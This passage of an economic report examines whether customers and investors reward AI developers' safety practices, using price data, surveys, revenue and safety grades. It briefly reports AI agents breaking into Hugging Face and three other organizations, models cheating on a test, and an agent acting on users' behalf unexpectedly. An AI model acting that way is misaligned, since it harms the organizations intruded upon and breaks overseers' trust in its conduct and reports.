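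Customers also hedge by *multihoming*, which means using several competing products at once. Fradkin found that users of two coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, collectively relied on a mix of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models, though individual users may not have mixed them. Using firm-level records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms gave more than 90% of their use to a single model. OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure, so a firm with two models was usually buying from one developer.

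Four in five consumers have tried a second assistant, and Zou found that 43% rely on different assistants for different tasks. Customers who already have an alternative can easily leave a developer after a scandal. But they can also keep using a product they don't trust for tasks where trust doesn't matter to them, so the developer loses less business.

### Price

Demand for AI models responds little to price, according to Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They compared each model's price with its use across 100 trillion tokens and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only about 0.5 to 0.7% more use. On the same trend line, a model at half the price would have 3 to 5% more use.

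That conclusion is too strong, because the trend line compares different models, and more expensive models tend to be better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 13 times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash and was still used about one and a half times as much. But its customers might have left if Anthropic had doubled the price.

Demirer and colleagues held quality constant by comparing sellers of the same model. The developer of an *open* model publishes its *weights*, the numbers that the model learned in training, so any company with enough chips can sell access to it. A price 10% lower was associated with about 12% more use. This overstates the response to a developer's price cut, because customers give up no quality by switching to a cheaper seller of the same model, and because OpenRouter's software chooses the seller for many customers, partly on price. A developer's 10% price cut probably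 increases use by somewhere between 0.6% and 12%.

The shrinking share of the leading American laboratories is the clearest sign that price might matter more now. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) estimates how many of OpenRouter's tokens went to closed models (those with unpublished weights) from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four laboratories | Their share |
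|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four laboratories lost share in the first half of 2026 even though use of their closed models nearly tripled, because use of all other models grew almost sixteenfold.

Low prices alone do not explain the timing. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it charged $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1-preview, the comparable model in Taboga's price list. But the four laboratories' share was almost the same a year later. By mid-2026, customers could choose among several cheap, high-quality models. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored within about five points of the best closed model on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's benchmark index. Running the whole set of tests cost $712 with GLM-5.2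 and $3,443 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Price may therefore matter most once cheaper models are good enough.

Three single weeks are also thin evidence of a trend. Demirer and colleagues report that in 2025 open models' share of OpenRouter rose from 25% to 45% by August and fell back to 25% by December. The July 2026 week began four days after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, when many customers were presumably trying it out. Taboga also counts the four laboratories' open models, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS, among the others.

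Token share also doesn't measure share of spending. Nagle and Yue found that closed models cost on average six times as much as open ones. If that ratio still held in July 2026, and everything outside the four laboratories' closed models sold at open-model prices, those closed models' 23% of tokens would have accounted for about 64% of spending.

Price probably mattered more to OpenRouter's customers in 2026 than in 2025, but these customers can switch most easily. Some businesses have switched too. Taboga mentions Lindy, a startup that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

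DeepSeek and Alibaba make the two families of open models that OpenRouter's customers used most in the year to November 2025, and neither company had published a safety framework when the Future of Life Institute graded it. When customers move to such developers for lower prices, the average safety of the practices behind the models they use falls through selection by association, even if no customer intends it.

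### Popularity

Customers may stay with a product because they know it, have it at hand, or are used to it. Zou asked people which assistants they had heard of, which they had used in the past month, and which one they used for most of their tasks. The last column shows the share of each assistant's users who used it for most of their tasks.

| Assistant | Heard of it | Used it in past month | Main assistant | Main users among users |
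|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99% | 86% | 58% | 68% |
| Gemini | 96% | 77% | 25% | 33% |
| Claude | 79% | 34% | 7% | 21% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 79% | 35% | 4% | 12% |
| Grok | 69% | 20% | 2% | 9% |
| Meta AI | 77% | 21% | 0.6% | 3% |

ChatGPT has slightly more users than Gemini, but more than twice as many people use it as their main assistant. Default placement doesn't explain this lead, since Google and Meta can put their assistants in front of people who already use their other products. Placement alone can achieve little. Meta offers its assistant inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and 77% of respondents have heard of it, but fewer than one in a hundred rely on it. Gemini has done better from a similar position. People who use it as their main assistant are the least likely to use another for other tasks, and Zou describes it as a settled default.

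Habit keeps people with the assistant they already use. When respondents scored their reasons for staying with their main assistant, even Claude's users, who gave habit the lowest score of any major assistant's users, rated it 3.3 out of 5. They gave 4.0 to how well the product suited their needs. Leaving also gets harder over time, because people's past conversations and saved preferences stay behind, and businesses have to rebuild the links between the model and their other software.

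User-approval ratings measure which answers people like, and people may like an answer that is wrong or harmful. On the website Chatbot Arena, for example, people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

Popularity slows market selection, because users would be slow to leave a well-known developer that became careless and slow to move to a careful newcomer. Habit probably protects ChatGPT, much as demand protected the factories that Foster and colleagues studied.

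### Trust

AI assistants rank differently by consumer trust than by size. Zou had respondents rank the providers they trust. Among those who ranked both providers in a pair, 59% put Claude above ChatGPT, 66% put Claude above Gemini, 60% put ChatGPT above Gemini, and 57% put Gemini above Copilot. These comparisons may overstate trust in less familiar products because they exclude anyone who didn't rank both, and only 592 people ranked both Claude and ChatGPT.

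The gap in trust between users and non-users is widest for Claude. Among its users, 76% rank it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who know of it but don't use it. The gap for ChatGPT is 24 points. Among people who know of ChatGPT but don't use it, 54% rank it in their top three, and the equivalent figure for Gemini is 60%. Zou concludes that well-known companies inherit trust from their brands, while a challenger has to earn it through use.

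But people who trust a product are also more likely to choose it. Suppose that using Claude changes nobody's opinion of it. About 43% of people who have heard of Claude use it, so the two percentages imply that roughly 56% of people who have heard of it trust it. The survey would then give the same results if 58% of those who trust Claude used it and 23% of those who don't trust it did. It is easy to believe that trust makes people two and a half times as likely to use it. Zou acknowledges that a survey taken at a single time cannot separate the two explanations.

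Whether trust comes before or after use affects how the market rewards safety. If people choose an assistant because they already trust it, a good reputation wins customers. If they try Claude for some other reason, such as its coding ability, and come to trust it afterwards, that trust might help Anthropic keep customers but wouldn't bring in new ones. Respondents may also trust an assistant more because it answers well, in which case the survey's measure of trust partly reflects capability.

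The survey also measured trust, mainly in the sense of whether a company will treat its own users well. Zou asked about it because people tell assistants private things. This kind of trust concerns the buyer's own safety, and someone can trust Anthropic with medical questions without having any view on whether its models would help a stranger make a weapon.

An experiment within the survey measured how much people would pay for this kind of safety. Each respondent made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans, or neither. The plans varied at random in their monthly price, whether staff could read conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou estimated the dollar value of each feature by comparing its effect on people's choices with the effect of adding a dollar to the price. People would pay $11.20 a month to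 keep human reviewers out of their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. For the most sensitive tasks, they would pay $15.24 to avoid human review.

Real behavior suggests these figures are too high. More than 80% of respondents say they worry about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% have ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% don't know whether their assistant trains on what they type, although anyone can read a company's data terms before paying. Knowing the policy was associated with a larger increase in protective steps, such as deleting history or using temporary chats, than an extra point of worry on a five-point scale. If people overlook a safety feature they could read about in a few minutes, they are unlikely to reward safeguards that only experts can test.

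What users want may conflict with the safety of others. To catch someone using a chatbot to plan an attack, a developer's staff may need to read the conversation. By Zou's figures, a developer that promised never to read conversations could charge more, but it would be less able to detect misuse. This resembles the New York garages that kept customers by passing cars that should have failed. None of the hypothetical plans offered protection for other people, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone would pay for it.

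### What companies pay for

Companies have more reason than consumers to care about trust, because a model's mistake can lose them clients or lead to a lawsuit. Some people in the industry therefore claim that companies prefer safe or predictable models to the most intelligent ones. Aubakirova and colleagues make a similar claim, interpreting the heavy use of Claude Sonnet models at premium prices as a sign that companies will pay more for frontier models they trust.

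Their evidence can't support much of this. They note that their data leaves out most use of AI by companies, and they inferred buyers' motives from usage records without asking any buyers. The records would show the same heavy use of an expensive model if its customers simply thought it wrote better code.

Buyers don't reliably pay more for AI when more is at stake in a task. Demirer and colleagues found that OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $0.16 per million input tokens for legal tasks, where mistakes can be costly. That was slightly less than they paid for translation and far less than the $1.40 they paid for help with search-engine rankings. But Aubakirova and colleagues found that health and finance tasks cost more than average, which they attribute to demand for accuracy.

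The higher price buyers pay for closed models is better evidence that they want something besides intelligence. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 87% less than closed ones with the same benchmark score, yet closed models kept most of the market in 2025. Buyers may have seen abilities in closed models that benchmarks missed, or they may have distrusted open models because of weaker brands, privacy worries or poorer support.

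Taboga thinks assurance accounts for part of the difference. Banks, hospitals, law firms and public bodies need documented data handling, independent audits and a supplier they can hold liable, and downloaded model weights come with none of these. He reports that users cite such concerns as reasons for not moving to open models, and adds that Chinese laws requiring companies to cooperate with state intelligence make some buyers even warier.

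These assurances protect the buyer and are a condition of purchase. Suppose a hospital is choosing among three developers. A scores 6 for safety and 8 for capability, B scores 8 and 7, and C scores 4 and 10. The hospital rejects any developer that scores below 5 for safety, then buys from the most capable one left, which is A. Someone who saw only that it chose A over C would conclude that it values safety more than capability, and someone who saw only that it chose A over B would conclude the opposite.

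Surveys that ask buyers for their reasons are easy to misread. A hospital could truthfully answer that safety comes first, because it would never buy an AI system without it, and still give a supplier no credit for exceeding its safety requirements. To tell whether extra safety affected the choice, a survey would have to ask why the buyer rejected each of the other suppliers on its list.

Zou's survey covers individuals, but some of their stated reasons concern work. When respondents declined to use AI for coding or work tasks, the most common reason was cost. Distrust was the most common reason only for companionship, and worry about data only for personal advice. Employers' purchases do not closely follow users' trust either. Employers or schools provide 72% of Copilot's paid plans, a far larger share than for any other assistant surveyed, although Copilot ranked last of the four assistants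 compared on trust. Employers may trust Microsoft's contracts more than their staff trust its assistant, or may find it convenient to buy from a company that already supplies their other software.

Companies may still value predictability, which is different from the safety of people outside the company. The Azure firms that did more than 90% of their AI use with one model may have wanted a system whose behavior they knew, though difficulty switching would produce the same pattern. Buyers also tolerate some unpredictability. Moonshot AI acknowledged that Kimi K3 sometimes makes unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are unclear, but demand was still so high that the company had to pause new subscriptions.

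## Market share, revenue and funding set against safety grades

It is hard to establish why buyers choose one developer over another, but sales, user numbers and investments show which developers have grown. The Future of Life Institute has graded developers four times since December 2024, so we can check whether those with better grades grew faster afterward.

### Seven developers side by side

The table lists each developer's grades from the Index's December 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026 editions, in that order, followed by the score behind the newest grade. "Firms paying" is the percentage of American businesses in one large sample that paid the developer in October 2026. "Main assistant" is the percentage of assistant users in Zou's June 2026 survey who relied mostly on the developer's product. *Run-rate revenue* is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A dash marks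 a missing figure.

| Developer | Grades | Score | Firms paying | Main assistant | Run-rate revenue | Valuation or funding | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C, C+, C+, C+ | 2.66 | 44.8% | 7% | $81 billion | Market value of about $1.4 trillion | Opus, Fable |
| OpenAI | D+, C, C+, C | 2.28 | 40.6% | 58% | $50 billion | Seeking up to $20 billion at a value of $1.25 trillion | Sol, Astra |
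| Google DeepMind | D+, C−, C, C | 2.01 | – | 25% | – | Belongs to Alphabet | None listed |
| Meta | F, D, D, D+ | 1.32 | – | 0.6% | – | Pays for AI from its other businesses | None listed |
| xAI | D−, D, D, F | 0.65 | 6.3% | 2% | – | Belongs to SpaceX, which raised $75 billion in June 2026 | None listed |
| DeepSeek | Ungraded, F, D, F | 0.47 | – | – | – | Grew out of a Chinese hedge fund | None listed |
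| Mistral | Ungraded until 2026, then F | 0.33 | Under 1% | – | – | €11.7 billion in September 2025 | None listed |

The last column is a crude measure of capability. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) names four model families as the highest performers, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. Ara Kharazian is the lead economist at the corporate card company Ramp, and his list covers the expensive models that American businesses buy most. It leaves out Google, whose models led the OpenRouter marketplace for part of 2025.

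The table gives some support to the idea that markets reward safer developers. In Zou's survey, 90% of consumers mainly use one of the three developers with the best safety scores, and the top two lead among businesses. The five developers with a consumer figure have an average safety score of 1.78. Weighting each score by the developer's main users raises the average to 2.19, so consumers lean toward developers with better grades. Mistral has the lowest score and hardly any paying American customers.

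OpenAI has eight times as many main users as Anthropic despite its lower safety score. Meta ranks fourth for safety, and almost nobody relies on its assistant. xAI received a failing safety grade in July 2026, yet its parent company had just raised $75 billion on the stock market (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). That money is weak evidence about xAI in particular, because the investors were also buying a rocket and satellite business.

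The business column also understates the reach of developers that publish open models. A company that downloads a DeepSeek or Mistral model, or rents it from a cloud provider, pays the developer nothing and doesn't appear as its customer.

### Who counts the customers

Ramp tracks payments by more than 70,000 American businesses and counts a firm as a customer of every developer it pays. Its percentages are therefore not market shares, and Anthropic's can rise without OpenAI losing customers. In October, 56.8% of the firms paid for some AI. Since 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, at least 28.6% paid both, which is nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's customers.

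Сизов (2026) points out in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* that Ramp's customers lean toward technology companies and that its data leave out large firms that manage their spending through other providers. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, Kharazian says he sometimes questions the value of the measure, now that more than half of businesses pay for AI and many pay several developers.

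Ramp's investors also have a stake in the result. Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026) lists about a dozen that have also invested in Anthropic, including Coatue and Founders Fund. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) reports that both firms are likely to join OpenAI's current funding round, so at least some of Ramp's investors would gain whichever company wins.

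The most widely quoted market share estimates come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. In December 2025 Menlo estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what companies spent on language models, up from 12% in 2023. It put OpenAI at 27%, down from 50%, and Google at 21%, up from 7%. Articles often repeat Menlo's numbers without mentioning its investment. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, for example, credits Claude with 42% to 54% of companies' coding work and OpenAI with about 21%. It cites "independent enterprise survey data", but the figures match Menlo's.

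Menlo put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in 2025, but OpenAI led in Ramp's data until May 2026. The gap might come from bias, or from Menlo counting dollars while Ramp counts firms. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of spending on the two companies. If those businesses preferred Anthropic, it would have led in dollars long before it led in customers.

Vinod Khosla, whose firm was the first venture capital investor in OpenAI, argues that tokens processed matter more than revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*. OpenAI looks better by that measure because it charges less per token than Anthropic does.

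### How much revenue each company has

Anthropic's revenue figures come from the prospectus for its stock market listing in November, and US law holds companies liable for misleading investors in a prospectus. Its run rate rose from about $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's revenue comes from people who have seen its presentations to investors. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts its run rate at about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's projection for the quarter. OpenAI expects its actual revenue for 2026 to be about $35 billion, because sales were much lower early in the year.

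Anthropic also includes sales through cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, as *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) explains. In late September, press reports put OpenAI's run rate at around $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, then put it at $50 billion. If partners' sales made up the whole difference, OpenAI was about level with Anthropic, which was at $71 billion at the end of September. onvista's *OpenAI* (2026) estimates that partners' sales would raise OpenAI's figure to only $61 to $63 billion. Anthropic is ahead on either count, but by much less than the gap between $81 billion and $50 billion.

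This problem affects growth rates less. If each company keeps counting revenue the same way and its partners' share of sales stays about the same, the effect of the counting method cancels out when we divide one quarter's revenue by another's.

### What happened after each grade

Comparing a developer's safety grade with its revenue from the same month cannot show which came first. The developer may have grown because of its good practices, or growth may have paid for its safety staff. Comparing each edition of the Index with later growth avoids part of this problem.

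The July 2025 edition gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C. Anthropic then grew much faster. The share of Ramp's firms that paid Anthropic rose from 16.6% in October 2025 to 44.8% in October 2026, while OpenAI's share was 40.6% in both months, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times as large as a year earlier. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue nearly tripled from a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*.

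The December 2025 edition gave both companies a C+, though Anthropic scored higher. Their revenues over the next three quarters, given here in billions of dollars, were far from equal. Anthropic's first-quarter figure is its nine-month total minus the other two quarters.

| | January–March 2026 | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
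| Anthropic's part of the two | 45% | 63% | 63% |

If we hold each company's safety score at its July 2026 level, the revenue-weighted average rises from 2.45 in the first quarter to 2.52 in the third. The shift in revenue share between these two companies, whatever caused it, therefore raised the average safety score by 0.07. The rise is small because the companies' scores are close together. Even if every OpenAI customer had moved to Anthropic, the average could not have passed 2.66.

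The July 2026 edition gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and xAI an F, and dropped xAI from fourth place to seventh. This time the best-graded developer had no clear advantage. In the third quarter OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% and Anthropic's by 47%. In October Anthropic's run rate rose by 14% while OpenAI's did not change. xAI, which Ramp lists under its new name SpaceXAI, was growing fastest of the three. By Kharazian's figures, the share of firms paying it rose from about 3.5% in August to 6.3% in October, while Anthropic and OpenAI each gained about one percentage point.

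Although a small company can grow quickly from a few new customers, xAI gained more than its rivals even in percentage points, right after its grade had fallen from D to F. That would be hard to explain if customers cared much about the practices behind the grades, though two months is a short time.

Ramp's data also differ from Anthropic's accounts for the autumn. Spending by Ramp's firms on Anthropic's tokens fell 13% in September and rose only 0.5% in October, when Anthropic reported its 14% jump. Anthropic's new revenue must have come largely from customers outside Ramp's data, such as very large companies, foreign companies, and those that buy through cloud partners. These customers may have different reasons for buying, so Ramp's data are a poor guide to why Anthropic grew in the autumn.

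### Better models

The quality of Anthropic's models is the most obvious rival explanation, and OpenAI's releases provide a rough test of it. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal chart of OpenRouter data, reports that OpenAI received about 20% of customers' spending on the two companies in January. Its share rose to nearly 60% after it released GPT-6 in September, then fell to the mid-30s after GPT-6.2 was received much less favorably.

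The Institute published no new grades during the autumn, and the two companies' safety practices are unlikely to have improved and worsened quickly enough to explain the swing. The release of a good model followed by a disappointing one fits the timing much better. OpenAI also cut its prices in this period, so the swing may reflect price as well as quality. OpenRouter's customers can switch more easily than most, so the swing is larger there than it would be elsewhere. But OpenAI's overall run rate followed a similar path, growing by more than 70% in the third quarter and then not at all in October and November.

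Few firms changed suppliers outright during the GPT-6 boom. In September, the share of firms on Ramp paying OpenAI rose by only 1.1 percentage points. Many firms evidently already had accounts with both developers and moved some of their work from one to the other.

Kharazian attributed the slow adoption of Anthropic's expensive Fable 5 model in the summer partly to price and partly to data-retention requirements that he said regulators had imposed. Anthropic had annoyed some customers by telling them that it must keep their Fable data for 30 days, and OpenAI responded by advertising stronger privacy protections. If Anthropic kept the data to catch misuse, this safeguard cost it sales.

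### Coding products

Much of Anthropic's growth came from programmers. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) attributes the rise in Anthropic's revenue run rate from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May mainly to adoption by businesses and to Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that The Wall Street Journal also partly credits Claude Code for Anthropic's lead in sales. InterCapital puts the tool's own run rate at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion three months later.

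Anthropic also sells its models to companies that make rival coding tools. Two customers that its prospectus doesn't name provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025. Freedom Bunker guesses they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which had brought in about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's earlier annual run rate of $5 billion. In October 2026, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

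These buyers aren't the ones most likely to pay for safety. InterCapital argues that Anthropic's legal duty to the public and its published safety research attract regulated industries, but Kharazian finds that the heaviest spenders are mostly venture-backed start-ups in technology, finance and technical services. The typical start-up of this kind spent $76 per employee per month on AI, compared with $7 at firms owned by private equity funds. Ramp's data miss many banks and hospitals, so regulated buyers may matter more to Anthropic than the data suggest, but they can't explain the boom among programmers.

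Existing customers also account for most of the growth. Anthropic reports *net revenue retention* of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Its total revenue grew about thirteenfold over twelve months. If both figures cover the same period, those older customers provide roughly nine-thirteenths, or 70%, of current revenue. A good reputation might help win customers, but those who now spend nine times as much have probably found more uses for the product.

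xAI helps to separate coding from safety because it has the coding product without the grade. Kharazian thinks it is following Anthropic's path, with a strong coding tool and then a popular general-purpose agent, and he calls it the fastest-growing software company in Ramp's data. The same route to growth apparently works for a developer that failed the Index.

### Access to customers

OpenAI's lead among consumers owes a lot to reaching them first. It has 1.2 billion weekly users, but only about 100 million of them pay. Dan Niles, a fund manager quoted by Asianet Newsable, contrasts OpenAI's focus on consumers "who are used to getting internet services for free" with Anthropic's early focus on businesses. This difference, rather than safety, would explain how Anthropic can earn more than OpenAI with a small fraction as many users.

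Anthropic is now gaining among consumers in some places. In India, downloads of its app rose more than fifteenfold in a year, while downloads of ChatGPT fell by 21%. But Anthropic again started from a low base, and many Indians who wanted ChatGPT had probably already downloaded it.

Good access does not guarantee success, though, as Meta's assistant showed. Google has done much better from a similar position, but the two companies differ in safety grade, model quality and many other ways, so almost any explanation would fit.

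### Whether growth pays for better grades

Having more money might lead to better safety grades, rather than the reverse, because rich companies can more easily afford safety teams, outside tests and long reports. This may well explain part of the gap between the top and bottom of the table. A small developer has fewer people to write the documents that the Index's reviewers read.

Greater financial resources do not explain Anthropic's lead in safety grades. Anthropic already had the best grade in December 2024, when its annualized revenue was only about $1 billion. OpenAI still had higher revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and Alphabet and Meta are far richer than either company was then. Anthropic's grade has stayed at C+ in three successive editions, while its revenue has grown more than tenfold.

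A reputation for safety may help a developer hire good researchers, which could lead to both good safety grades and growth. Sales data would then show only that customers liked Anthropic's models, even if its reputation for safety had attracted the researchers who built them.

### Investors choose before profits do

Competition selects for profitable firms only if firms have to cover their costs from what they earn. In the third quarter, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, so revenue covered less than half of its roughly $21 billion in operating costs. Without investors' money, it would have had to draw on its savings or cut its spending by about half, even with the same products and customers. It has already raised $122 billion this year, according to Exame, and that money let it train models and cut prices faster than its sales could support.

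Anthropic depends less on outside money for its daily costs, with an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of nearly $17 billion in the same quarter. But it has promised to spend about $900 billion on computing and other purchases over the coming years, and it sold shares on the stock market to help pay for them. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the total it raised at over $107 billion.

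onvista shows how little room OpenAI has. Its payment obligations until 2030 add up to $750 billion. If revenue grows by 40% a year, it will take in a total of $746 billion by then, before paying for anything else. Investors therefore decide how long OpenAI can wait for profits, and they have become less willing. In September it hoped to raise $30 billion at a value of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it had cut this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and still hadn't completed the round.

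Exame attributes this reluctance to OpenAI's large losses, the contrast with Anthropic's small ones and a general worry about spending on AI, and does not list safety as a reason. Before the listing, the financial data company PitchBook scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 in *Anthropic* (2026), but warned that the score could fall to 5.5, depending on factors such as whether the founders kept control and whether the trust that oversees the company kept its status. Such a score measures how much investors can rely on the company's structure, but is little evidence of how well its models resist misuse.

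On the day Anthropic listed, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and said that the company would not bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The shares opened 34% above their initial price. By early December, during a wider fall in AI shares, the company's value had fallen to about $1.4 trillion, slightly below the $1.5 trillion at which it had listed. The promise evidently didn't scare investors away, but the share price doesn't show that they paid extra for it.

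Some investors had other reasons to buy. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC put in $26 billion of the total. These companies make chips or rent out computing power, so they profit when AI developers buy more of either. Other investors hedge, as consumers do when they use several assistants. An investor that owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI has helped both to grow, and its investments are weak evidence of which it thinks is better.

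Safe Superintelligence is the clearest example of investors paying for a safety brand. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded the company in June 2024 and said it would release no product until it had built a safe system more capable than humans. It raised $1 billion that September, and investors reportedly valued it at $32 billion in April 2025. It had no customers or revenue, so the market cannot have favored it through sales or profit.

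Investors in Safe Superintelligence may have been backing Sutskever's record as a researcher more than his commitment to safety. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised about $2 billion in 2025 for Thinking Machines Lab, which had not yet released a product and did not make safety its main selling point. Her case suggests that a famous founder from OpenAI was enough to attract a great deal of money. Still, Safe Superintelligence's safety brand did not prevent it from raising money, even though its pledge to release nothing for years would put off investors who wanted quick returns. The company's survival so far isn't evidence that its strategy works, because mistaken investors can also keep a company going.

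### How little seven firms can settle

Chance could produce much of what the table shows. If growth were unrelated to safety grades, the best-graded of seven developers would still be the fastest-growing one time in seven. Success can also be measured in many ways, and with five unrelated measures, the best-graded developer would come first on at least one 54% of the time. Real measures overlap, so the true figure is lower, but someone looking for a measure on which Anthropic leads would still have a fair chance of finding one.

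Even a real effect would be hard to detect with only seven developers. If we had good growth figures for all of them and found a correlation of 0.5 between their safety grades and their later growth, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.4 to 0.9, which covers everything from a moderate penalty for safety to a very strong reward. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of seven firms would find a statistically significant result only about one time in five.

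Adding the rival explanations makes this problem worse. An equation with terms for safety, capability, coding products, access to customers, price and wealth, plus a constant, has seven unknowns, so it would fit seven firms exactly, as in the earlier example with three.

A different measure of safety might also change the ranking. According to figures in iAfrica, Anthropic's best models cheated about five times as often as OpenAI's best on Gray Swan's test for cheating. By that test OpenAI is safer, and Anthropic's faster growth in early 2026 would be evidence against the idea that the market rewards safety.

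Repeating the comparison for all four editions of the Index is closer to running one test than four, because Anthropic has had the best grade in every edition and has had the same founders, focus on businesses and lead in coding throughout.

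## What customers and investors did after refusals and failures

Seven developers are too few to show whether safety helps a company commercially, but comparing one developer's sales before and after an event avoids part of the problem, because its founders, brand and main line of business hardly change in a month. If its growth changes soon after the public learns that it refused a contract on principle or lost control of a model, customers may be responding to the event.

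The table lists five events that allow such a comparison. The xAI figures are estimates of its share of the American chatbot market, and the others are run-rate revenue.

| Event | Date | Before | After | How long the change lasted | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Defense Department's terms | Late February 2026 | $14 billion in mid-February | $19 billion in early March | Fast growth until the summer | New models, Super Bowl advertisements |
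| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | About $29 billion at the end of June | About $50 billion at the end of September | No clear fall | New models, lower prices |
| Anthropic discloses that its models broke into three organizations | 30 July 2026 | $65 billion in July | $71 billion at the end of September | Two slow months, then a 14% rise in October | OpenAI's GPT-6, rules on keeping customers' data |
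| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September 2026 | About $50 billion at the end of September | About $50 billion at the end of November | At least two months | Cool reception of GPT-6.2 |
| xAI's Grok makes sexualized images of real people | December 2025 to January 2026 | 14% in December | 18% in January | Unclear | Promotion on the social network X |

### Anthropic's refusal

On Friday 27 February, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Trump administration ordered government agencies to stop using Claude and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours later. The deal OpenAI took over was worth up to $200 million, according to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

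Consumers reacted within a day. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that Claude reached first place among American app downloads on Saturday. By Wednesday it had also passed ChatGPT in Google's American app store. Knop's *After dispute with Pentagon* cites estimates by the market research firm Sensor Tower that Claude's downloads rose by as much as 51% and that people uninstalled ChatGPT at nearly four times the usual rate.

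Most of Claude's climb in the iOS app rankings came before the refusal. EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the app ranked 42nd on 8 February and had been in the top ten almost every day since. Anthropic had run a Super Bowl campaign about OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and 9to5Mac dates Claude's first appearance in the top ten to 13 February, two weeks before the government acted. However, the last few places in an app chart usually take many more downloads to gain than the earlier ones.

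OpenAI shows no clear sign of lasting loss from the boycott. 9to5Mac reports that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million subscribers in late February. By November, those figures had grown to about 1.2 billion and 100 million. OpenAI might have grown faster without the boycott.

People who switched may not have been rewarding safety in general. President Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", so some probably downloaded Claude to oppose him. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* points out that Anthropic loosened its policy on delaying dangerous models that same week, and Claude still rose to the top of the charts. People notice a public quarrel with the government much more easily than a reworded safety policy.

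Anthropic's revenue also rose quickly. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) reported in early March that Anthropic's run rate had passed $19 billion, up 36% in two weeks. That is about 17% a week, compared with 6% or 7% between the end of 2025 and mid-February and about 8% between early March and late May. But Anthropic had already announced a run rate of $14 billion on 12 February, so the rise may have taken three weeks. In that case the rate was about 11% a week, closer to the rates before and after.

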